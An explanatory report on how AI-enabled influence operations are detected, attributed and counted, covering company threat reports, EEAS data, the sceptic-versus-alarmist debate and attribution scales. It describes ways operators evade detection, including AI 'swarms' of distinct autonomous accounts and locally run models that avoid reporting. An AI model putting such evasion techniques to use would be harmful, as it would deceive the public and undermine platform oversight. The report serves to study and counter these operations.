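# Measuring AI-enabled influence operations when attribution is politically contested

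## What AI-enabled influence operations are and who reports them

An influence operation is a coordinated effort to sway an audience that hides who is behind it or what they want. States, firms that sell the service to clients, and occasionally lone individuals run these operations, usually through fake social media accounts, imitation news sites and paid advertising. An operation is AI-enabled when generative AI, meaning software that produces text, images, sound or video on request, is used for some identifiable part of the work. That part can range from translating a post to running the accounts.

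Nobody knows how many AI-enabled influence operations exist. Any estimate of the size of the problem starts from the cases that someone found, traced to a culprit and chose to publish. Governments, companies and political parties often have reasons to dispute each of those steps.

### The basic terms

One example is the International Burke Institute, which presented itself as a community of experts with a street address in Israel and published a "sovereignty index" that flattered Russia. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned a group of ChatGPT accounts that promoted the institute. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), the users were very likely in Russia and had told ChatGPT to hide any linguistic clues to that. OpenAI also checked 36 articles that the institute had posted under its experts' names and found that 34 were copied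 from elsewhere on the internet. One paper on migration carried the name of an Australian professor of food science. ChatGPT played a modest part in the campaign, writing social media posts that pointed to the institute's website, while the operators filled the website by other means.

OpenAI reserves the term "influence operation" for deceptive attempts of this kind, but academics can use it more loosely. *Influence Operations in Social Networks* (Pastor-Galindo, Nespoli and colleagues, 2025) describes deliberate activities to sway public opinion and manipulate decisions, without requiring disguise, and notes that researchers have reached little consensus on how to describe the subject. Read literally, its wording would cover a state broadcaster that is open about who owns it.

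An inauthentic account is one whose operator uses it to deceive people about who the operator is or where they come from. Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* policy forbids such accounts on Facebook and Instagram. One probable example is the Instagram account of "Ani", who was presented as a 25-year-old from Berlin with honest opinions about Armenia. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes Ani as a likely AI-generated persona, part of a Russian network that was trying to help one party in Armenia's June 2026 election. A real Berliner who posted the same opinions under her own name would have broken no rule. Meta calls a network's activity "coordinated inauthentic behavior" when false identities are central to the network and its operators work to evade detection or to look genuine.

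European officials prefer the term "foreign information manipulation and interference", or FIMI. The definition dates from *Foreign Information Manipulation and Interference* (2021), a two-page paper from the European External Action Service (EEAS), the EU's diplomatic service. FIMI is a pattern of behaviour, mostly legal, that could harm values, procedures or political processes. Foreign states, foreign non-state groups or their proxies carry it out in a manipulative, intentional and coordinated way. The content need not be false. One network that Meta removed in 2026 promoted genuine Reuters and Politico articles to Americans because they featured Kirill Dmitriev, a Russian presidential representative. The EEAS concedes that intent is hard to prove, and proposes to infer it from the repeated use of the same combination of techniques.

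Attribution is a judgement about who carried out or sponsored an operation, who can be different people in different countries. Meta traced a 2026 network that praised military cooperation between Moscow and the Sahel to France and Spain. It then found links to foreign freelancers who were likely working for Russian individuals. An analyst would file the case under France and Spain if classifying it by operator, but under Russia if classifying it by sponsor.

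An incident is a smaller unit than an operation. The EEAS (2026) defines an incident as an action by one or more actors who pursue specific objectives and intend to deceive, and several related incidents can make up a campaign. An operation that released one forged news video a week for a year, each with its own target and burst of fake accounts, would count as one operation but about fifty incidents. The 540 incidents that the EEAS documented in 2025 are therefore not a count of operations.

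The base rate is the true frequency of operations in a stated population and period, whether or not anyone found them. If a hundred operations targeted an election and investigators found twenty, the base rate is a hundred and the detection rate is 20%. For some other harms, a company can estimate the base rate directly. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) give the prevalence of nudity and of bullying, which reviewers estimate by labelling samples of content. For influence operations, Meta offers case studies instead. A reviewer can recognise a nude photograph on sight, but can't distinguish a single post by Ani from an ordinary user's post.

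### From an operation to a statistic

An operation has to pass through five stages before it can appear in a statistic:

run → detected → attributed → published → entered in a database

The Burke Institute went through the first four in about eighteen months. Its website was registered in February 2025. OpenAI's investigators found the operation through AI-generated social media posts and shared what they knew with Meta, which found and removed 24 accounts and Pages. The operators had spent about $6,400 on advertising, some of it paid in Guatemalan quetzales. Both companies attributed the activity to people in Russia, and neither named a sponsor. OpenAI added that a handful of real people in Israel may have represented the institute at conferences, and that it could not tell how they were connected to the operators in Russia. Both companies published their findings in August 2026, so anyone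 compiling a database from company reports will find the operation twice and has to recognize it as the same one.

Much of this was luck, because OpenAI would have had nothing to find if the operators had written their posts by hand or used an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run in private.

Cases are lost at every stage of reporting. Losses at detection are the hardest to measure because undetected operations go unrecorded. The EEAS, for example, does not monitor every region or language, and it describes its data as a "selective, time-bound sample". Losses at attribution are easier to see. The EEAS left 65% of its 540 incidents unattributed, although they showed signs of coordination with Russian or Chinese infrastructure. Counts by country leave those incidents out, although the total includes them.

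Organizations that detect influence operations choose which ones to report. Meta, for example, states that its threat reports do not aim to cover every network it acts against. Databases built from published reports can be more selective still. Pastor-Galindo and colleagues used a database of 81 campaigns that researchers at an American policy institute had coded by hand from such reports. All 81 targeted elections or referendums between 2014 and 2024, so a campaign about soldiers in the Sahel would have been excluded, however well documented.

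Suppose people ran N operations in a given period, and d, a, p and c are the shares that pass each successive stage of detection, attribution, publication and coding. The database then holds N × d × a × p × c cases. With invented figures of 100 operations and shares of 50%, 50%, 80% and 80%, it holds 16. If next year's edition holds 24, the number of operations may have risen to 150, or it could equally have stayed at 100 while investigators detected 75% of them rather than 50%. The database alone cannot show which happened. The formula also leaves out false positives, such as a group of real activists whom an analyst mistook for a troll farm.

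### Who reports, and what each can see

AI developers see the accounts on their own service and what users type into them, which sometimes includes influence operators' internal documents that few other observers get to read. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a group that used ChatGPT to polish its internal work reports and write code to automate logins across several social networks. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that another user, whom OpenAI tied to Chinese law enforcement, asked for help editing status reports on a wider set of covert operations.

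A developer can see little of what an influence operation does outside its own service. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes "Stop News", a Russian operation aimed largely at Africa. The operators cut scripts into two-sentence snippets and had ChatGPT turn each one into a prompt for another company's video generator, which OpenAI could not identify. OpenAI had also overestimated the operation's success in 2024, when it gave weight to apparent partnerships between Stop News and websites based in the UK. Later research, some of it by VIGINUM, the French state agency that tracks foreign digital interference, indicated that the operators had probably invented the partnerships and had used technical flaws to plant content on those sites. OpenAI then lowered its assessment. Operators also move between developers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes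 a Chinese influence operator who used more than one AI model.

Social platforms can see logins, devices, phone numbers, payments and the ties between accounts, and they rely on these more than on content. Meta's *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* (2019), published when the company was called Facebook, explains that it acts on behaviour, not on who the actors are or what they say, so it can remove a network without learning who paid for it. Operators know what platforms look at and prepare for it; one Iranian network that Meta removed in 2026 connected only through American and Canadian IP addresses. A platform has little view of activity on other platforms, and it has to judge from the finished content whether AI was used. When Meta reported that every influence network in its August 2026 report had used generative AI, it was referring to AI use it could identify.

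A platform can also detect accounts long before it can tell what they are for. Meta found about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts mass-produced in Pakistan and judged that their makers were probably letting them age for later use. It classified them as fraud. It is not known who would have bought them.

Governments can draw on intercepted communications, informants and the legal power to demand records. The US Department of Justice, for instance, linked the early infrastructure of Doppelganger, a long-running Russian campaign that uses spoofed websites, to three named Russian organisations. But outsiders often cannot inspect the evidence, and governments have reasons to expose their rivals' operations and keep quiet about their own or their allies'. The United States has also cut back much of its official capacity for this work. Some public bodies do not rely on secret evidence. The European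 External Action Service (EEAS), for example, bases its reports on monitoring and open-source research, so it has the same limits as outside analysts. In 2025, 88% of the items it logged were on X, partly, it says, because data there is easier to access.

Private analysis firms and academic groups work mostly from public posts. They look for accounts that share text, timing, images or web domains, and they can follow an operation across several platforms, which no single platform does well. GLOBSEC, a think tank in Slovakia, drew attention to a fictitious polling institute in Moldova before Meta tied it to a Russian network. Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop* describes machine-learning models that identify unattributed pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts on X. These analysts cannot see logins or payments, so they can show that accounts act together more easily than they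 can show who runs them. They also depend on the platforms for some data. Meta, for example, opens its archive of data from removed networks only to researchers it considers qualified.

Journalists can obtain evidence that the others lack, such as a leaked contract or an account from a former employee. A leaked contract may name the client and the budget, but it may also be forged or exaggerated by the contractor. Leaks are a poor basis for counting operations because they depend on when a source decides to talk. Journalists also do the same open-source work as analysts. Philstar.com, a Philippine news site, independently uncovered part of a China-origin network on X that OpenAI had been tracking as "Nine—emdash Line". The accounts had kept posting after OpenAI banned their operators from ChatGPT.

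### How the public record began

The modern record starts with the Russian campaign around the 2016 US presidential election. The Internet Research Agency, a Russian company, ran fake American accounts and groups on the major social networks. Mueller (2019), the special counsel, gave the official account in *Report On The Investigation Into Russian Interference In The 2016 Presidential Election*. According to Lawfare's summary, *What the Mueller Report Tells Us About Russian Influence Operations*, the agency bought over 3,500 advertisements for roughly $100,000, and Facebook estimated that the agency's accounts reached as many as 126 million people. Facebook published its first findings on the agency in 2017. From 2018 it issued regular takedown notices, including one on 32 Pages and accounts in Meta's *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior* series. The notices became quarterly reports and then,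 according to Meta's own list, twice-yearly ones. Meta counts more than 200 takedowns since 2017, including those for cyber espionage and organised harassment.

AI developers began public threat reporting in February 2024, starting with OpenAI. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has since published cases too, one of which involved an actor that OpenAI had already banned. These companies have a kind of evidence that earlier observers lacked, so some of the growth in known AI-enabled cases since then must come from better detection. By October 2025 OpenAI had reported disrupting over 40 networks, a figure that covers every kind of misuse. Of the seven case studies in its October report, two concerned influence operations, and the others dealt with malware, phishing, scams and Chinese users' plans for surveillance tools.

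## Deciding what to count, and what the dispute is about

Someone who asks how big the problem is may want to know any of five things: how many operations exist, who sponsors them, what AI added to them, how many real people they reached, and whether they changed anyone's mind or vote. Even for a single campaign, the answers can suggest different conclusions about the size of the problem.

The Internet Research Agency, a Russian company, ran a single campaign around the 2016 US election without generative AI. Facebook estimated that the campaign reached up to 126 million people. On Twitter, though, 1% of users saw 70% of the agency's content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout, as Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) note in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*. People who agree on all these facts may still disagree about whether to call the campaign huge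 or a failure.

### The sceptics' case

Many of the sceptics have investigated influence operations for a living. Hendrix (2024), in *Don't Hype Disinfo, Say Disinfo Experts*, interviewed three of them: Thomas Rid, a Johns Hopkins professor who wrote a history of disinformation; Olga Belogolova, who used to lead Meta's policy work on influence operations; and Gavin Wilde, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. Rid thinks Americans almost completely ignored Russian interference before November 2016 and were overstating it about a year later.

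Sceptics point out that most exposed operations reach almost nobody. In October 2022 Twitter gave outside researchers the posts of six Chinese and Iranian networks that had targeted the US midterm elections. Renée DiResta, who worked on the analysis at the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group, reports in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* that 592,333 of the 705,864 tweets, or 84%, got no likes. Her rule for reading such cases is that "evidence of effort is not evidence of impact". The EEAS, which has good reason to take the threat seriously, also concluded in March 2026 that most of the operations it follows win no meaningful engagement from real users. It made one exception, for Storm-1516, a Russia-aligned operation that spreads fake news stories through invented websites and paid influencers.

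Domestic politics supplies far more persuasion, and far more falsehood, than foreign operators do. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) argues that AI mattered less in the 2024 elections than "politicians' willingness to misinform, lie, and break other norms". Campaign ads on Google and Meta during the 2024 US presidential race cost $1.35 billion, roughly 200,000 times what the International Burke Institute's operators spent on ads. Even lawful campaigns with that much money struggle to change how people vote. People also mistake domestic opinion for foreign operations. When Belogolova was a threat analyst at Facebook, policymakers and others sent her hashtags they thought were Russian campaigns, and most of the time she found Americans talking to each other. *From Panic to Policy* (Wilde, 2024) concludes that a focus on foreign online manipulation "may be empirically and politically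 misplaced".

Exposing an influence operation can also amplify it. Rid told Hendrix that "sunlight is actually not the best disinfectant", and that it is sometimes best to ignore an operation with no clear impact. After reading hacked documents from inside Russia's Doppelganger campaign, he concluded that its biggest boost had come from "the West's own anxious coverage" (quoted in Lawfare). The Internet Research Agency seems to have understood this. Just before the 2018 midterms, it put up an easily traced website, usaira.ru, to tell Americans that they were powerless to stop the agency. Rid adds that contractors in Moscow and Washington both have reason to exaggerate these campaigns to the people who pay them.

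None of the three thinks that disinformation is a hoax, and Rid says that ignoring it also helps adversaries. Following the advice to keep quiet about weak operations makes counting harder, because it removes real cases from the record. Belogolova described a compromise from her time at Meta, which was to publish reports so regularly that they became boring and to say plainly when an operation reached few people.

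### The alarmed observers' case

Somebody caught every failure the sceptics cite. DiResta, whose figures on the midterms help the sceptics, explains why this matters in the podcast *The GoLaxy Revelations* (Rozenshtein, Benson and colleagues, 2025). The Internet Research Agency's staff "would get the slang wrong". To hide their poor English they copied other people's posts, and at one point they put their own logos on memes from Turning Point USA, a conservative youth group. Investigators found accounts through the bad slang, the copying and the stolen profile photographs.

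A language model can write in the right slang without copying, and an image generator can produce photos of a person who doesn't exist, including holiday photos with an invented family. DiResta and her colleagues predicted in 2020 that operations would become "much, much harder to find". If they are right, the operations on record are increasingly those whose operators made some mistake other than copying text or reusing photos of real people.

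AI also makes operations cheaper to run. Schroeder and colleagues worry about "swarms", groups of AI-controlled accounts that keep stable identities, pursue a shared goal and adjust to how people respond, with little human supervision. One operator could run thousands of these accounts. Detectors usually look for accounts too similar to be independent, so they may miss a swarm whose accounts each have their own vocabulary and posting times. Operators can also run models locally to avoid the companies that might report them. According to OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), China's strategy for what it calls "cyber special operations" favours locally run Chinese open-weight models.

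Many of the people who used to look for influence operations have lost their access or their jobs. The Stanford Internet Observatory published more than 70 analyses of takedowns and operations between 2019 and 2024, and has since closed. X, formerly Twitter, largely stopped sharing information with other companies and researchers. The observatory found, in one of its later checks, 81 accounts on X that Meta had already linked to China. The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, warns that AI is making foreign influence harder to detect and that cuts to US agencies "have come at a particularly bad time".

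The claim that we see only failed operations is more convincing about their number than their reach. An operation that reaches millions of people has millions of potential witnesses, including journalists and fact-checkers. Storm-1516, which did best at reaching real audiences, is also one of the best documented. Investigators are more likely to miss operations that are small or that work slowly inside closed groups.

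So far AI has not removed the mistakes as thoroughly as DiResta feared. *Cheap Tricks*, by the social network analysis firm Graphika, found that known campaigns had become faster and larger but their content was still low quality. Graphika's *Ordinary Outrage* describes a separate case in which accounts with AI-written posts joined Telegram channels, where users complained about "bots" and administrators deleted the accounts' posts. An alarmed observer can reply that these operations were also caught, so they may not be representative of those that escape detection.

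### Where the two sides differ

| Question | Sceptics | Alarmed observers | Do they differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many operations exist? | Counts take in domestic talk and repeat reports | Counts miss the operations that made no mistakes | Yes, sharply |
| Who sponsors them? | Analysts blame foreign states too readily | Foreign states are persistent sponsors, alongside domestic elites | Mostly over emphasis and individual cases |
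| What did AI add? | Speed and volume, at low quality | The same so far, and soon the ability to pass unnoticed | About the near future |
| How many people did they reach? | Almost nobody, in most known cases | Almost nobody, in most known cases | Hardly |
| Did they change minds or votes? | Mass persuasion rarely works | Past campaigns did little, but slow effects on trust and norms are plausible | Yes, about what comes next |

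Sceptics would lower the count by removing cases that were never covert operations, and alarmed observers would raise it to include operations that nobody has found. Both can be right, since a list may contain ten mistakes and still omit fifty real operations.

The disagreement over minds and votes is about how people form opinions. Schroeder and colleagues argue that people look to their peers when deciding what to think, so a crowd of fake peers could shift a community's sense of what everyone believes. They call these harms conditional and say their extent will depend partly on platform design. Simon and Altay reply that voters have loyalties formed over years and that new information usually moves them only a little. Neither side has much direct evidence on generative AI. Of the 86 papers the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reviewed, only nine claimed to measure the technology's impact. All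 nine were one-off studies, such as tests of whether people could tell AI-generated content from human work.

### Units of counting

Much of the apparent disagreement about scale comes from people counting different things.

Posts are the easiest unit to inflate. Portal Kombat, a Russia-aligned network that poses as a news aggregator, publishes around 10,000 articles a day across 101 websites. In five days it publishes more than the 43,000 items the EEAS recorded across all the operations it followed in 2025. Few people visit the sites, and Schroeder and colleagues think their main audience is software that collects text to train AI models.

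Counting accounts gives a better idea of the resources behind an operation, but the total depends on which accounts the investigator includes. In June 2020 Twitter released data on 23,750 accounts from a Chinese campaign. It withheld another 150,000 that the operators had hacked or stolen from real users, as Jacob Wallis of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute recalls in a collection by Jackson and Smith, *What It Takes to Investigate Influence Operations*. The campaign therefore had about 24,000 or 174,000 accounts, depending on whether the withheld ones are counted. Totals can also obscure what the accounts posted about. In the summer of 2026 X announced that it had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese inauthentic accounts, about 200 of which had posted about American AI and energy policy. DiResta complains that politicians then spoke as if all 200,000 had been campaigning against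 data centres.

Incidents are closer to events, but somebody has to decide where one ends and the next begins. Operation Overload, a Russia-aligned campaign that imitates news organisations, made more than 700 videos in 2025. That exceeds the EEAS's worldwide total of 540 incidents, so the EEAS can't have counted every video as a separate incident. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, counts false claims instead. It counted 18 false claims by Storm-1516 about France and Germany in the second half of 2025, with 147 million views in total, an average of about 8 million per claim. The EEAS says Storm-1516's content typically gets between 5,000 and 4 million views. The figures are compatible if a single claim appears in several videos or articles.

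Counting by sponsor tends to produce the smallest numbers. Doppelganger, a second operation called Undercut and a group of invented news brands all belong to one Russian company, the Social Design Agency, so an analyst could record three operations or one sponsor. But one cluster of accounts may also work for more than one sponsor. The EEAS found a network of bots on X that boosted content from both Overload and Spamouflage, a long-running operation aligned with China. The network looked like a service for hire with at least two customers.

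The sponsor can even determine whether a case is counted. *FIMI monitoring templates* (2026), a set of forms for recording foreign manipulation from the Brussels research group EU DisinfoLab, lets analysts start from suspicious behaviour, but an incident qualifies only if a foreign actor took part. A governing party's network of fake accounts aimed at its own voters would not qualify. Data collected under this rule therefore can't be used to test one of the sceptics' main claims, that domestic operations outnumber foreign ones.

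### Information manipulation sets

Most people think of counting operations, but these are hard to count because somebody has to judge which incidents belong together. Analysts have often made that judgement differently or not explained it. EUvsDisinfo, an EU project that tracks Russian disinformation, complains that reports use "incident", "operation" and "campaign" interchangeably and that "Doppelganger" became a catch-all for many pro-Kremlin activities. EU DisinfoLab's *Building a common operational picture of FIMI* (2026) says the rapid growth of incident monitoring has led to duplicate reports and "inflated perceptions of scale". Sceptics make the same complaint, but here it comes from people who want more done about foreign manipulation.

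VIGINUM's remedy, which the EEAS adopted, is the information manipulation set. A set is a collection of behaviours, tools, techniques and resources that analysts presume to come from the same actor, even if they don't know who that actor is. Cybersecurity analysts use a similar idea, the "intrusion set", to group break-ins that look like one team's work before they can name the team.

Scala (2026), in *Human-Centred Risk Mitigation for AI-Mediated Information Manipulation*, describes how an analyst might build a set of activity that appears coordinated. The analyst notices something odd, such as several new websites that share a server and publish the same story within an hour, then considers innocent explanations, including real activists or ordinary media interest. If coordination still looks likely, the analyst records which accounts, websites, themes and timings belong to the set and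 which alternative explanations remain open. New evidence can lead the analyst to enlarge the set, split it, merge it with another or abandon it. Naming the operator or sponsor is a separate step.

Sets are useful for counting because they can stay the same when an attribution changes. In March 2026 the EEAS listed Storm-1516 as aligned with Russia but unattributed. By September DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, could cite a public attribution to Russia's military intelligence. A count of sponsors would have needed revising, but a count of sets would have stayed at one. Sets can also reduce double counting. EU DisinfoLab wants platforms to label their takedowns by set, which would make duplicates such as the two Burke Institute reports easy to spot.

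The EEAS mapped nine sets in its 2025 data, but there may not have been nine operations. Spamouflage, for example, contains several clusters of accounts with different habits and purposes, so another analyst might have split it. Similar behaviour can also mislead analysts. Scala warns that real people who mobilise around a cause can look coordinated. An analyst who relied on the hired bots described above might have merged a Russia-aligned operation with a Chinese one. AI could cause the opposite error. If a model rewords every message, analysts lose the repeated phrases that link incidents and may record one operation as several.

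### Counting one case: "Tech and Tariffs"

A simple case illustrates the problem. OpenAI's *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (2026) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts, probably in China, that the company banned. The users wrote prompts in Simplified Chinese asking for short comments and cartoons that criticised American tariffs and technology policy. They wanted the cartoons to show President Trump and leave out Xi Jinping. Accounts on X that were probably inauthentic then posted the results.

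OpenAI also found a second group of X accounts, which had falsely claimed since late 2025 that someone had stolen their ChatGPT data. None of these accounts appeared to have posted text from OpenAI's models, but OpenAI judged that they were probably part of the same network. Accounts in this second group had reposted a message that the banned users had generated with ChatGPT. Accounts from both groups had also quoted the same post by an unrelated user within a few hours of each other. Every account that quoted it looked inauthentic, dated from late 2025 and had few or no followers.

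There was also a possible link to "Nine—emdash Line", the operation that OpenAI reported in October 2025. The X account that posted the Trump cartoon had shared images of the Philippine president, Ferdinand Marcos, that accounts from the earlier operation had used. OpenAI called this evidence "insufficient to conclusively establish a connection".

The number of new operations depends on which of the two links an analyst accepts.

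| Do the data-theft accounts belong with the ChatGPT users? | Do the ChatGPT users belong to Nine—emdash Line? | New operations | New AI-enabled operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 1 | 1 |
| No | No | 2 | 1 |
| Yes | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| No | Yes | 1 | 0 |

The top row is OpenAI's reading. The bottom row has no new AI-enabled operation because the ChatGPT users are counted under an existing case, which leaves only the data-theft accounts. The operators of those accounts may have used another company's model, but nobody has shown that they did.

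OpenAI's reading is the most reasonable, though the link between the two groups on X is weaker than it looks. A hired network would also repost and quote the same material for several customers, as the bots that served Overload and Spamouflage did, so the accounts could share a supplier without sharing a sponsor. OpenAI was also investigating an attack on its own reputation, and outside researchers did not have the login data that might have settled the question. The Marcos images are even weaker evidence, since anyone can copy a picture.

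The sponsor is also uncertain. Some prompts used the vocabulary of China's public security system, and one user called the accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for commenters who flood a platform. OpenAI concluded that the activity probably served the Chinese Communist Party's interests but could not establish which institution the users worked for. In the same report, it treated a campaign about data centres as a separate operation by different users. Counting that campaign would add one to every row of the table.

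Reach is the same in all four rows. OpenAI placed the activity in the lowest category of the Breakout Scale, investigator Ben Nimmo's six-step measure of how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. Most of the posts had drawn little or no response.

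## Attributing an operation step by step

An analyst who has decided which accounts belong together still has to work out who ran them and on whose behalf. Pamment and Smith (2022), in *Attributing Information Influence Operations*, reviewed 59 reports and found that only 19 made their own attribution, while 26 cited someone else's and ten added evidence to someone else's. The underlying data usually belonged to Twitter or Facebook, which did not release it. The platforms also told a few trusted research teams about takedowns in advance, so that the teams could publish at the same time, and suggested evidence for them to examine. A reader could easily mistake the platform's and the team's announcements for independent findings.

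Pamment and Smith proposed a framework for attributing operations more openly, written for NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga and a European centre in Helsinki that studies hybrid threats. Smith, Pamment and colleagues tested it on Russian campaigns in *Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations* (January 2026), a joint project of the Riga centre and Ukraine's Centre for Strategic Communications. Governments on one side of the war in Ukraine back both partners in that project, so it is worth checking how far the conclusions follow from the evidence.

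### Evidence and where it comes from

Analysts who use the framework sort their evidence by kind and by source. Technical evidence consists of digital traces such as domain registrations, logins and payments. Behavioural evidence concerns how the operators work, including when they post and how they disguise a story's origin. Contextual evidence covers the content, its timing and the motive it suggests. Any of these can come from open sources, from the private data of a platform or security firm, or from classified intelligence. The framework's last column is a legal and ethical assessment, in which the analyst decides whether to name anyone.

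| Source | Technical | Behavioural | Contextual | Legal and ethical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Domain ownership, IP addresses, business ties | Posting times, shares, follows | Content, language, politics, who benefits | Lawsuits, research ethics, personal danger |
| Proprietary | A platform's internal data | The same, with fuller platform data | The same, plus earlier takedowns that may be linked | Commercial and political interests, data protection |
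| Classified | Intercepts, company data obtained by warrant | The same, plus intercepts and informants | The same, plus secret political assessments | Strategy towards the country concerned, protection of sources |

Two pieces of evidence in the same category can differ greatly in value. Smith and colleagues examined fondfbr.ru, where a fabricated story that Ukraine had deported children to Spain originated. The site belonged to a foundation set up by Yevgeny Prigozhin, who also founded the Internet Research Agency. A "private person" had registered the domain through a big Russian registrar, and the site shared an IP address with about 1,700 others. It also used free security certificates, which expire after 90 days, so it renewed them about that often, like everyone else who uses them. Smith and colleagues concede that no single item proves anything but argue that together they raise confidence.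 They can't raise it much, because cheap Russian websites tend to have all these features at once. The stronger evidence is Prigozhin's connection with the foundation, which was already public.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank, had much better evidence when it searched for websites that the Russian state broadcaster RT was using to get around the EU's 2022 ban. Some new sites used RT's name servers, the machines that direct visitors to a web address, and shared a Google Analytics account with known RT sites. The analysts counted a site only if it matched on at least two such indicators. An unrelated site would very rarely share RT's analytics account by accident, although it might if its owner had copied the code of an RT page.

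Behavioural evidence is often more useful for showing that someone lied about a story's source than for identifying who lied. For example, at least 17 Kremlin-linked outlets carried a false report that Georgian and Ukrainian soldiers had attacked each other. The citations led back to the Telegram channel of the propagandist Andrey Marochko, but the state news agency TASS had published the story before he did.

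To compare such behaviour across cases, analysts tag it with DISARM, a public catalogue of about 390 techniques. Tseng, Fernandez Toledano and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to do the tagging in *An Agentic Operationalization of DISARM for FIMI Investigation on Social Media*. In 595,814 Telegram comments from the months before Moldova's 2025 election, the agents found more than 30 previously undetected Russian bot accounts. A second data set held posts by Chinese accounts that a platform had already labelled as part of an operation. Agreement with those labels shows that the agents can reproduce the platform's judgement, which may have been wrong.

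The legal and ethical assessment affects what the public learns, though it adds no evidence. An agency may withhold its findings to protect an informant. An analyst may decline to name an EU citizen who repeats Kremlin arguments, since that is lawful speech, but publish the name if a Russian company is found to be paying them.

### Who to name, and how far to blame a state

Smith and colleagues list four levels of precision at which an analyst can attribute an operation:

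1. Actors based in country X.
2. Individuals associated with organisation Y.
3. Organisation Y, which is associated with country X or acts on its behalf.
4. Named individuals who work for organisation Y on behalf of country X.

Each level requires evidence that the previous one did not. Login data may be enough for the first, but the third requires something like a procurement contract. The second level's wording, "associated with", leaves open whether the organisation's leaders knew, since soldiers who run fake accounts may be following orders or moonlighting. Many published attributions use even vaguer terms, and Pamment and Smith criticise "Kremlin-backed" for creating confusion about what a government did.

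A case at the first level can go into a table of countries of origin but not into a table of state sponsors. Readers often confuse the two and take "an operation from Russia" to mean "a Russian government operation".

Identifying the organisation behind an operation doesn't settle how much blame its government deserves. Smith and colleagues assess this using a ten-step scale that Healey devised for hacking, published in *Beyond Attribution* (2012). Healey thought analysts suffered from "attribution fixation", the belief that they could not judge which nation was behind an attack until the technical forensics were complete. Healey argued that policymakers often need to know which government to hold responsible more than they need to know who carried out the attack.

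| Step | The government's part | What an analyst would look for |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State-prohibited | Would help to stop the operation | Cooperation with investigators |
| 2. State-prohibited-but-inadequate | Wants to stop it but lacks the laws or skills | The same, without results |
| 3. State-ignored | Knows about it and does nothing | Awareness, and no official action |
| 4. State-encouraged | Encourages outsiders as a matter of policy | Officials repeating the operation's claims |
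| 5. State-shaped | Gives outsiders some support, such as informal coordination | Contacts with officials; content that changes when the official line changes |
| 6. State-coordinated | Coordinates outsiders and helps them, often secretly | Contracts, shared information, technical help, signs of large resources |
| 7. State-ordered | Has proxies run it on its behalf | Proof of command and of substantial support |
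| 8. State-rogue-conducted | Officials take part without their government's approval | Proof that nobody authorised them |
| 9–10. State-executed and state-integrated | Runs it with its own staff and resources | Proof of direct control |

The first two steps fit influence operations badly. A government can reasonably ban hacking, but most influence operations break no law, and Smith and colleagues doubt that a democracy could prevent them all without restricting free speech.

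Lawyers probably care most about the boundary between steps 6 and 7. In a statement collected by the CCDCOE, a cyber defence centre in Estonia, on how international law applies online, Canada holds that a state is responsible for wrongful acts by non-state actors who act on its instruction or under its direction or control. "Shaped" and "encouraged" would seem to fall short of that. Canada also distinguishes legal attribution from technically identifying an attacker and from publicly denouncing one, and holds that a state has no duty to publish its reasons.

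### The corruption campaign

The most detailed worked example in the study by Smith and colleagues is a campaign about corruption in Ukraine. Analysts at the Ukrainian centre used Osavul, an AI-driven monitoring platform, to collect more than 130,000 messages about corruption from the second half of 2023. They found 86 "information incidents", each a cluster of at least six messages on one theme. The messages claimed, for example, that President Zelensky was covering up corruption or that Ukraine was reselling Western weapons.

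For technical evidence, the analysts examined 50 of the incidents and found several Telegram channels reposting the same item within one to three minutes. Many of the posts came from one channel, Politika Strany, and channels posing as local Ukrainian news outlets reposted them. Osavul had also flagged 462 sources as affiliated with Russia and 223 as bots. Smith and colleagues rated this evidence moderate to high.

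They rated the behavioural evidence high. In one incident, 11 accounts left 19 nearly identical comments under posts by well-known Ukrainian media, accusing Zelensky and the United States of profiting from military aid. The wording matched templates that a Telegram channel called Digital Army of Russia had given its followers. They also rated the contextual evidence high, because the messages mirrored Russian state messaging and became more frequent after Zelensky's visit to Washington in December 2023.

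To place the campaign on Healey's scale, Smith and colleagues ruled out steps from both ends. Russia showed no sign of prohibiting the campaign or being unaware of it. Rogue officials were unlikely to be responsible, since official channels promoted the same content. Nobody had found payments, contracts or orders, so the evidence did not support the higher steps. They concluded with high confidence (at least 80%) that the campaign was "state-shaped to state-coordinated".

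The evidence for "shaped" is reasonable, because the content followed changes in the official line. The case for "coordinated" is weaker. The study acknowledges that showing coordination often requires private records such as contracts, and this investigation had none. Smith and colleagues instead treated the campaign's infrastructure and bots as signs of state resources, but companies and enthusiasts can afford bots too. Their wording is also inconsistent, because their conclusions place the campaign between "state-shaped" and "state-directed", and the second term isn't on the scale.

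A bigger problem is how the analysts chose the incidents. They classed an incident as pro-Kremlin partly because its message agreed with Kremlin propaganda, so their later finding that the messages mirrored Russian state messaging was a result of their own selection criteria.

### The inference in odds

Smith and colleagues argue that their confidence is high because several kinds of evidence converge, but they don't show how much each kind contributes. Bayes' rule is a way to do that. The analyst begins with a prior, the probability that the suspect is responsible before looking at the evidence, and turns it into odds. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The analyst then multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence:

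ratio = how often the evidence appears if the suspect did it ÷ how often it appears if the suspect did not

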